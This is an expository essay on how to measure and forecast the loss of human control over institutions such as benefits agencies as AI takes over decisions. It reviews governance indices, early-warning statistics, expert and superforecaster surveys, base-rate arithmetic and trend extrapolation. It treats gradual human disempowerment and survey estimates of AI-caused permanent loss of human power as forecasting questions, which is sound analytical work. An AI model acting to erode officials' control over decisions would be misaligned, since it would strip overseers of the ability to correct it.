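Political scientists already measure the quality of institutions. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several thousand experts to rate countries on hundreds of questions, such as whether the highest court rules independently of the government. Its data go back to 1789. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine ratings from many sources into six scores for accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulation, the rule of law and corruption.

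These indices can detect some kinds of lost accountability. V-Dem's 2020 report stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy after a decade in which the government gained influence over the courts and media. But expert ratings are partly opinion. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of a worldwide decline in more objective measures, such as how often rulers lose elections, and suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic.

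Neither index measures whether people still determine what an institution decides. A court can be independent of the government even if its judges sign whatever their software drafts. If Albania's AI system Diella decided every tender and bribery fell, the country's scores for corruption and government effectiveness should improve, even if officials could no longer change how the system ranked bids.

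National averages also hide changes in single agencies and come out once a year. For most of the World Bank project's history, its researchers set each year's world average to zero, so the scores could not show a decline that affected every country equally.

V-Dem could fill part of the gap by asking its experts whether officials can explain an automated decision, change the rule behind it and see the new rule take effect. Few experts would know the answer for more than a handful of agencies, so audits inside the agencies would probably be more reliable.

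### Slower recovery as a warning

Some researchers look for warnings in how quickly an institution recovers from small disturbances. A system approaching a threshold often takes longer to recover, a pattern called critical slowing down.

Suppose a benefits agency normally has a stable backlog of claims. Each month, a share a of last month's deviation from the normal level persists, and a new random shock with variance s² arrives. Once the process has settled down, its variance V must satisfy V = a²V + s². Therefore

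variance = s² / (1 − a²)

| Share of a disturbance that persists each month (a) | Variance, as a multiple of s² | Months until less than 10% of a disturbance is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 45 |

Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly quadruples the variance, even though the shocks are no larger. If a strike adds 1,000 claims to the backlog, about 60 remain after four months when a is 0.5, and about 660 when a is 0.9.

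Doubling the size of the shocks would also quadruple the variance, so an analyst should estimate *a* too, from how closely each month's backlog resembles the last. A reliable estimate takes a lot of data. With two years of monthly figures and a true value of 0.5, the estimate could easily fall between about 0.15 and 0.85.

Archaeologists have found this pattern in some past societies. In *European Neolithic Societies Showed Early Warning Signals of Population Collapse* (2016), Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan used radiocarbon dates to estimate population changes in nine regions of Europe after farming arrived. In seven of them, both the variance and the persistence of disturbances rose before the population collapsed. In *Loss of Resilience Preceded Transformations of Pre-Hispanic Pueblo Societies* (2021), Marten Scheffer and colleagues used tree rings in old timbers to date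 building activity year by year among the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest. They found signs of slower recovery before several major upheavals.

Radiocarbon dates are a rough guide to population. The uncertainty in each date also blurs neighbouring years together, which can make disturbances look more persistent than they were. The researchers also started with societies they knew had collapsed or changed, and Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) that this kind of selection can produce apparent warnings by chance. There is also the separate question of how many stable societies would have shown false warnings.

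Sometimes no warning appears. Two of the nine Neolithic regions did not show the full pattern. *Tipping Points* (Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen, 2010) found no such signals before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the warmings. A large enough shock can push a system over a threshold while it is still recovering quickly from small ones. An institution can also change because someone decides to change it. If a minister orders an agency to switch to AI next weekend, no one could have predicted the order from the agency's past backlogs.

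A steady handover may not involve a threshold, and it could even produce the opposite signal. Software doesn't strike or take holidays, so if AI cleared every surge of claims within days, a and the variance would both fall. The agency would then look more resilient while its officials were losing control of its decisions.

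## What surveys and conditional forecasts say

An agency can measure how much control its officials have already lost. To forecast what will happen next, researchers often ask experts for dates and probabilities. They also ask for conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of one thing assuming another has happened, such as economic growth if AI advances quickly.

### Growth, work and wealth at three speeds of AI progress

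Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts of this kind for the American economy. The Forecasting Research Institute and economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of very accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of about eight hours on their answers.

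Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, it could run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

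AI had to be able to do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, but nobody had to be using it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were slightly more sceptical, giving the slow scenario 45% and the rapid one 13%.

Participants then forecast the economy given everything they believed about AI, and again on the assumption that each of the three scenarios had come true. The economists' median answers, overall and for the rapid scenario, were:

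| | Recent figure | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

Even the growth and wealth concentration forecast under rapid AI progress have American precedents. Growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the forecast fall in the share of adults in the workforce, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. People in AI companies and AI policy expected faster growth of 5.3% a year by 2050 if progress is rapid, still far below the 19% a year that Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires.

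The economists' median forecasts come with wide uncertainty. Under rapid AI progress, their typical 80% range for 2050 was 1% to 7% for economic growth and 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the workforce. A share of 45.5% would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven diffusion, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power, chips and data centres. Participants who forecast the fastest growth expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs. A few of them doubted that American output would still be a useful measure, or that the United States would still exist.

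The researchers invited 4,866 experts and kept the answers of only 121. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers. They acknowledge that the survey's historical charts may have pulled forecasts towards past trends. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating AI's progress on tests.

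### Whether economists disagree about AI or about its effects

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite after splitting the variation in the economists' forecasts into its sources.

| Source of variation | Growth in 2030 | Adults in the workforce in 2050 |
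|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 84% | 60% |
| Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI | 16% | 40% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The last row is so small partly because these economists expect rapid progress to have modest effects. The middle half of them put its probability between about 7% and 20%. Assuming rapid progress raises their median growth forecast for 2030 by only 0.8 points, so a 13-point difference in its probability changes expected growth by about 0.1 points. When they assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a difference of 1.6 points. If they had expected rapid progress to raise growth to 20% a year, the 13-point difference in probability would have changed expected growth by about 2.3 points. The finding therefore holds for people who expect AI's effects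 to be modest, but may not hold for a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth.

The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts economists' disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. This probably matters little, because their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. Karger and colleagues add that people may have interpreted "rapid" differently, since many expected software to advance faster than robots.

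The result suggests that better evidence about adoption would resolve more of the disagreement over how institutions will change than better tests of AI would. Two economists could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether a benefits agency will have reorganised to use it.

### Every task by 2047, but every occupation by 2116

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. Some forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

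The 69-year difference is strange, because an occupation is made up of tasks. In both questions, respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". If everyone had followed that instruction, none of the difference would reflect the time society needs to adopt the technology. Sarma and colleagues, however, describe the later date as one that requires deployment.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap between the tasks and occupations forecasts. Respondents may have ignored the instruction, or thought of physical work only when considering occupations. Before the occupations question, they also answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and tried to name one of the last jobs machines would master. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. (They most often named work in computing and mathematics,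 although programmers have since adopted AI faster than workers in most fields.) Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

Question wording can move such dates by decades. Half the respondents gave a year for each of several probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. Both groups saw the same definition of machines that can do every task, but the 50% date was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

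The 10% dates are also evidence against a simple lag. The forecast chance of machines doing every task reached 10% in 2027, and the chance for every occupation reached 10% in 2037. If respondents had just added 69 years for adoption, these dates would be 69 years apart instead of ten. Respondents might have expected a short lag if AI advances quickly and a long one if it advances slowly, but nobody asked them about this. The 2116 date also depends partly on curve-fitting, because people who gave probabilities for set years usually went no further than 50 years ahead.

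Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect people to have AI that is better than them at everything and leave it unused for generations, even while it does the AI research. His objection is convincing if the 69-year gap is meant as an adoption lag. The survey doesn't show how much of the gap comes from lag and how much from the wording of the questions, so the gap is not a usable estimate of how long institutions would take to change. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to the two questions, which gives a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

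AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026. Its combined forecasts moved earlier again:

| Year of survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The survey answers date from December 2024 and appeared 21 months later. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of those invited replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled.

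### What has to happen by each date

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month. In spring 2026 they forecast whether and when there would be artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

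Given this assumption, the experts' overall estimate of the chance of such AI by 2050 is roughly 40%, or half of 80%. The figure is rough because it multiplies medians that may come from different people, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" would still overstate what they said.

In another LEAP result, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best described AI. The institute first reported this as the probability of the rapid scenario and corrected it after criticism, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The two measures differ because an expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would also answer 23%, even though she saw no chance of most panellists choosing it.

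On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the dates are much earlier. In July 2026, its central forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and about 1,900 the second.

Weakly general AI means a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also score 90% on a test of everyday reasoning about pronouns, score in the top quarter of students on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. A general AI system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and do very well on sets of exam questions and programming problems. Sarma and colleagues note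 that forecasts of when AI will pass tests like these have shortened from about fifty years to about five, even for tests that include robotics.

The gap between 2028 and 2098 exists partly because the questions differ. A system can pass a pronoun test long before machines can do every occupation. But forecasters also disagree. The LEAP panel and Metaculus both set high bars for general AI, yet their dates are about 18 years apart.

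None of these definitions refers to institutions. A benefits agency could use software to decide every claim even if that software couldn't assemble a model car, and the ability to assemble one doesn't mean an agency will let a system decide claims.

### Questions that come closer to who decides

Karger and colleagues asked how much of Americans' working time would involve generative AI. The economists' median forecast for 2030 was 10% of hours, or 24% if AI progressed rapidly, compared with about 3% in 2024. Participants also predicted which of 43 occupational groups would grow, including one for chief executives, senior officials and legislators. Both questions are about people at work, so the answers don't show how much those people would defer to AI. An official who approved everything her software recommended would still count as employed, and her hours would count as assisted by AI.

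AI Impacts has come closest to asking about control in its surveys, which include a question on the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the fourth survey the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was about 18%. But the question combines extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent who expects people to live comfortably without influence may not know how to answer.

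Other surveys cover power shifting between groups of people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that assumption, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. The conditional forecast doesn't distinguish between a dictatorship run by people and a government run by AI.

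MIT researchers asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), 23.5% put the centralisation of power among their top three concerns. The panel thought such centralisation was more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with cost-effective countermeasures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* reports a fear that AI companies will gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. In an October survey of 103 AI researchers, described in Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026), 28.2% chose structural effects as the main danger, a category that includes weaker institutions, economic upheaval and the power of a few companies. These surveys measured worry or harm, and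 none estimated when officials would lose control of a ministry or court.

### Writing a question about institutional control

Control may be missing from these surveys because it is hard to put into a question that somebody can later settle. A forecaster might ask:

*Will officials have lost effective control over claims at 10 or more of the 50 US state agencies that pay unemployment benefits by 31 December 2032?*

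An agency would count if software decided or recommended the outcome of at least 90% of its claims, and an independent audit in 2032 found one of two things:

- officials caught fewer than half of 200 errors that the auditors had planted among the software's recommendations;
- the agency's head ordered a change in how the software treats one kind of claim, and 90 days later a set of test claims still came out the old way.

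No state runs such an audit routinely, and the agencies in the worst condition have the most reason to refuse one. Suppose 15 agencies have lost control and 12 of them turn the auditors away. The auditors would find only three cases and resolve the question as "no". But counting every refusal as a loss of control would wrongly include agencies that refused only because they were short of staff.

Auditors using these criteria can also mistake poor reviewing for lost control. Officials who miss half the errors in software's work might miss as many in a colleague's, so the auditors would also need to plant errors in files that people had prepared. An agency that knew the date of its audit could train its reviewers for a month and let their attention lapse afterwards. Even if an agency failed both tests, its state legislature might still be able to change what the software did.

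The cut-offs are also arbitrary. The agency would count if officials caught 99 errors out of 200 but not if they caught 101, although its claimants would notice no difference.

A much easier question is whether any state will let software refuse a claim without an official's approval. A lawyer could answer it by reading the statutes, but the answer would cover only formal authority. A state would count as a "no" even if its officials signed every refusal after 96 seconds with the file.

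### Multiplying conditional forecasts

Because no survey asks directly about control, a forecaster might build an estimate from several steps. The numbers here are invented:

1. There is a 50% chance that by 2035 AI can do nearly all of a benefits agency's work.
2. If it can, there is a 40% chance that most such agencies hand their decisions to it by 2040.
3. If they do, there is a 50% chance that officials can no longer change those decisions in practice.

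The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. Mistakes in setting up the chain can greatly change the answer.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| All three steps | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% |
| Handover left out | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |
| Loss of control left out | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% |
| Unconditional probabilities for the last two steps | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1% |

A forecaster who leaves out the handover assumes that agencies adopt AI as soon as it is good enough. Leaving out the last step means assuming that an agency has lost control of its decisions if it uses AI for them.

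The mistake in the last row is harder to spot. If agencies hand over their decisions only when AI can do the work, the chance of a handover before anyone knows how capable AI will be is 20%, half of the 40% in the second step. The chance that officials lose control through a handover is 10%. Both numbers are correct, but they already include the probabilities of the earlier steps. Multiplying them by the 50% chance of capable AI counts that chance three times and the 40% chance of a handover twice, so the result is ten times too low.

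A chain also covers only one route to the outcome. Managers sometimes hand decisions to software that makes them badly. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a general handover even if AI cannot do the work well, and the same 50% chance that officials then lose control. This second route adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5%, which raises the total from 10% to 12.5%.

Readers can also misread published forecasts by dropping a condition. The 25% chance of two large democracies becoming authoritarian assumes rapid AI progress. If the probability of rapid progress were 14%, as the economists estimated, this scenario would add only 3.5 percentage points to the overall risk. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two estimates come from different groups and the 14% refers to 2030 while the 25% runs to 2040.

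Surveys offer some evidence for the first step of the agency example, but the forecaster has to guess the other two. If each of the three probabilities were ten points higher, the answer would be 18%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be about 5%.

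## Why institutional change is hard to predict from trends

Forecasters can estimate how likely agencies are to hand over their decisions to AI by asking people who study institutions or by extending a measured trend. Researchers have tested both methods on political and social questions. Experts have often done no better than simple rules, and a model that worked well in one decade did worse in the next.

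### Experts against simple rules

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) draws on about 82,000 probabilities given by 284 of them. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a government becoming more repressive, becoming less repressive or staying much the same.

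On average, the experts' forecasts were about as accurate as assigning every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than statistical rules that extended recent trends. Specialists in a country were hardly more accurate than well-informed outsiders, and accuracy fell towards chance for events five years away. Experts who drew on many ideas and often qualified their views did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

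People can learn to forecast better. Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency paid five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of events, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. One question, cited in *Compromising improves forecasting*, was whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through 31 January 2012. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won with forecasts from volunteers, and its best performers became the first "superforecasters".

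These forecasters had precise questions and usually learned the answers within months. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* links overconfidence to the kind of feedback people get, and notes that weather forecasters judge their own uncertainty particularly well. Nobody gets quick, repeated feedback on predictions about whether officials will still control a benefits agency in 2040. Skill at short-term questions may also not carry over to long-term ones. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI after months of discussion.

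### A tournament on social change

The Forecasting Collaborative, a group of researchers led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, used two tournaments to test whether social scientists could predict gradual changes in society (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). The organisers gave every team 39 months of data on twelve measures of American life, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarisation and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast some or all of these measures for each of the next twelve months.

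The organisers compared the social scientists' forecasts with those from three simple methods. One used the past average, another started from the latest value and added random changes like those seen before, and the last extended a straight line. The social scientists beat all three methods on only one measure, people's stated views about gender and careers. A sample of 802 members of the public, who saw the same data, did about as well as the social scientists overall, although the social scientists were more accurate on four of the twelve measures.

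Six months later, 120 teams made forecasts with the newer data and beat all three methods on five measures, but their errors on polarisation were about twice as large as those of a straight line. Only one of the best teams from the first tournament was also among the winners of the second, which suggests that winning depended a lot on luck. *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes four related studies in which psychologists also predicted no better than lay people.

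The tournaments covered the first year of the covid-19 pandemic, when past data were an unusually poor guide. Social scientists might forecast better in a calmer year, but a period in which AI was taking over institutions would not be calm either.

### Experts who underestimated AI

Forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several tests. The forecasters expected the best system to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022, but it scored 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that by the second year machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while superforecasters were still underestimating progress. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own expert panel.

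Even if experts underestimate how fast AI test scores will rise, they may not underestimate how fast institutions will change. Test scores depend mainly on AI developers, while a handover also depends on managers, lawyers, unions and voters. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, and many struggle to hire enough of them.

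Better AI can fail to speed up the people who use it. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much AI helps them. *AI 2027* was also more accurate about technology than about institutions, according to its authors' own grading.

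### Predicting which governments will fail

Statistical models of political instability come closer to the problem, because they try to predict when institutions will break down. The best known come from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of American researchers funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) looked for signs that a country would suffer civil war, genocide, state collapse or a sharp turn away from democracy within two years.

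"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" covers 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, in about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year). For the 117 episodes with usable data, the study compared each country with three from the same region that had stayed stable at the time, using conditions two years before the instability began. A model with only four variables told the two groups apart with over 80% accuracy. The type of political system was the strongest predictor.

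Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power peaked between 1995 and 2004, the period Goldstone's team had used to test it on new data. It performed relatively poorly in later years, and the Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

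Even at its best, the model would have raised many false alarms. Suppose it flags 80% of the countries heading for instability and wrongly flags 20% of the others. In the researchers' sample, where one country in four was heading for instability, 57% of the warnings would be right. But instability began in only 1.9% of all country-years, and at that rate only 7% would be right. Results in practice could be worse, because the stable countries in the sample had been free of instability for at least seven years, which left out many of the borderline cases.

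### When most alarms are false

The same arithmetic applies to any sign that humans are losing control of an agency. Suppose humans lose control of 1% of 10,000 agencies in a given year. A warning sign appears at 80% of the agencies where this will happen (its sensitivity) and is absent at 80% of those where it won't (its specificity).

| | Lose control | Keep control | All agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
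| Warning | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| No warning | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |

Only 80 of the 2,060 warnings are correct, or about 4%. The sign classifies 80% of agencies correctly, but an analyst who never issued a warning would classify 99% correctly while missing every loss of control. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a test for something rare.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of correct warnings to only 5%. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would cut false alarms from 1,980 to 99, and about 45% of warnings would be correct.

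A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response is cheap. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and catching a loss of control early saves $2 million. Auditing a randomly chosen agency saves $20,000 on average, which is less than the audit costs, but auditing an agency with a warning saves about $78,000. Suspending the agency's software at a cost of $1 million would not be worth it for the same warning.

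All these rates are invented. Nobody has measured how often agencies lose control, or how well a falling override rate or a growing backlog predicts it.

### Three curves through two points

Extrapolations from the same data can differ widely. In US Census figures, the share of firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. A forecaster could assume that the share will keep growing by the same proportion (an exponential curve), speed up and then slow down as it approaches 100% (a logistic curve), or keep rising by four points every eight months (a straight line).

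| Time after the second figure | Exponential | Logistic | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 29% | 28% |
| 3 years | 54% | 47% | 40% |
| 5 years | 99% | 65% | 52% |
| Time to reach 90% | 4.7 years | 9.2 years | 11.3 years |

The curves are within two points of each other after a year, so the next few surveys might not show which is right. After five years they differ by 47 points. The exponential curve must fail soon after that, because it would pass 100%. The logistic curve assumes every firm will eventually use AI. If 40% of firms never have a use for it, the share won't reach 90%.

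Rounding adds to the uncertainty. A rise from 18.5% to 21.5% and a rise from 17.5% to 22.5% would both be reported as 18% to 22%. But the straight line would reach 90% after about 15 years in the first case and nine in the second.

None of the curves measures who makes decisions. A lender that already uses AI to write advertisements could start letting it approve every loan, and the Census figure would not change. The figure could also reach 90% while people still made nearly all the important decisions.

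### Why the past is a weak guide

A better measure would solve only part of the problem, because there are very few comparable cases. Suppose auditors checked 300 agencies for a year and found that none had lost control. The true rate could still be 1% a year, since auditors would have about a 5% chance of finding no cases at that rate. Their findings would also cover only the AI systems in use that year.

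Forecasts of AGI have the same difficulty, since nobody can score them until AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked.

The firms that adopt AI first are often those with the most to gain, so a trend based on them may overstate how quickly others will follow. It may understate the pace if suppliers learn from early customers and make their products easier to use. A new law or court ruling could also stop a trend that had been steady for years. If people hide their opinions, as Kuran described, or wait until enough others have acted, as in Granovetter's threshold model, a trend could stay almost flat until shortly before a rapid change.

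Jedlička accuses Kulveit and colleagues of extending current trends while taking people's present attitudes for granted. He wants forecasters to pay more attention to single events that change the course of history. This is a fair warning about long forecasts, but it is hard to use to improve them because forecasters cannot list in advance the unexpected events that will matter.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

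Forecasts can also affect what they predict, a property called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues' main example is Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers began to plan around the trend and invested to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to do the same. Moore later called the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

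Jedlička points to a related idea in economics, "performativity", in which a theory helps create the behaviour it describes. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. Market prices moved closer to those the formula gave after traders began using it in the 1970s, and further away after the crash of 1987.

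A forecast about institutions could help bring about the change it predicts. If a respected institute predicts that most benefits agencies will let AI decide claims by 2032, suppliers may build products for them and ministers may worry about falling behind. The forecast could also alarm voters, who might stop the change. It would then score badly, and researchers would find it hard to tell whether the institute had been wrong or had prevented the outcome it predicted.

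### RAND's review and its triggers

Sarma and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasting for RAND, describing many of these weaknesses and suggesting how governments might plan despite them. They state that language models did the primary drafting. They saw no sign that the models' mistakes had biased the analysis in one direction, but accepted that different models might share blind spots. Most of the work they reviewed comes from blogs, forums and research organisations' websites, so little of it had been peer reviewed.

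The published text still contains at least one confusion, over the term "high-level machine intelligence". The summary defines it as machines that outperform people at every task, but a later chapter defines it as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. The chapter uses this easier standard to describe Grace and colleagues' survey, which actually asked about every task, so readers could misunderstand what the survey's 69-year gap compares.

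Sarma and colleagues rate growth in computing power and investment as robust signals of where AI is heading. They give their lowest rating to specific dates for AGI and to forecasts of its economic impact. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are rather than how often they have proved right. None of the signals measures control of institutions.

They recommend that governments decide in advance which events should make them reassess their plans. Besides the automation of more than half of AI research, they suggest reassessing when AI can complete software projects that take several weeks on its own. A later chapter warns against treating such thresholds as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to challenge it for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy.

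The two pieces of advice are compatible if crossing a threshold only obliges officials to review their plans. Officials could hold the review and change nothing, so the obligation would be stronger with a deadline and a prepared response. For example, if an agency's reviewers caught fewer than half of the planted errors in one quarter, its head might have 30 days to fix the problem or return those claims to staff.

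Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on demonstrated AI capabilities, and help for workers on observed effects such as job losses. Neither kind of evidence would reveal a loss of human control, so a response to that loss would have to be triggered by evidence from inside the institutions.

### What trends are good for

A strong argument for trend-based forecasting is that the alternatives are often worse. Simple statistical rules beat Tetlock's experts, and the Forecasting Collaborative found that teams were more accurate when they used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. Anyone who dismissed the trend in AI test scores in 2021 would have been badly wrong.

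Some trends have also lasted a long time. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters can check several trends against one another and be more confident when the trends agree. A trend also helps in an argument, because people who expect something different have to say what will break it. The claim that institutions are unpredictable fits any outcome, so a legislature can't use it to plan.

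This defence is strongest when forecasters measure what people care about and don't forecast far ahead. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. The results would show which forecasters deserve more weight. Forecasters in a similar tournament could predict what share of planted errors the reviewers at 20 named agencies will catch next year. But one-year forecasts would often come too late for a legislature that needs three years to change a law.

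### Conditional questions and scenarios

A forecast is more useful to officials if it shows how their choices would affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still can't tell whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely. Forecasters could instead estimate the chance that an agency loses control within five years if it tests its reviewers every quarter, and the chance if it doesn't.

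Suppose the answers are 10% and 25%. The 15-point difference may not be the effect of the tests, because agencies that choose to run them probably also have more careful managers. The question would be better if a lottery decided which agencies had to run the tests, since the two groups would then be alike on average.

For longer periods, planners can prepare for several scenarios without agreeing on how likely each one is. Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think it improbable. A benefits agency might consider three possibilities:

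- its caseload grows until officials approve the software's recommendations without reading the files;
- its supplier changes the software so that AI decides most claims, and the agency has a week to respond;
- voters turn against AI, and parliament gives the agency six months to return to human decisions.

Trained caseworkers would be valuable in all three cases. A ten-year contract that made it expensive to change suppliers could be a problem in the second and third.

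Scenarios are less useful for estimating probabilities. When Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios, many judged too many outcomes likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. A vivid story about an agency losing control can make that outcome seem likelier without adding any evidence, so forecasters should write down their probabilities before they read the scenarios.
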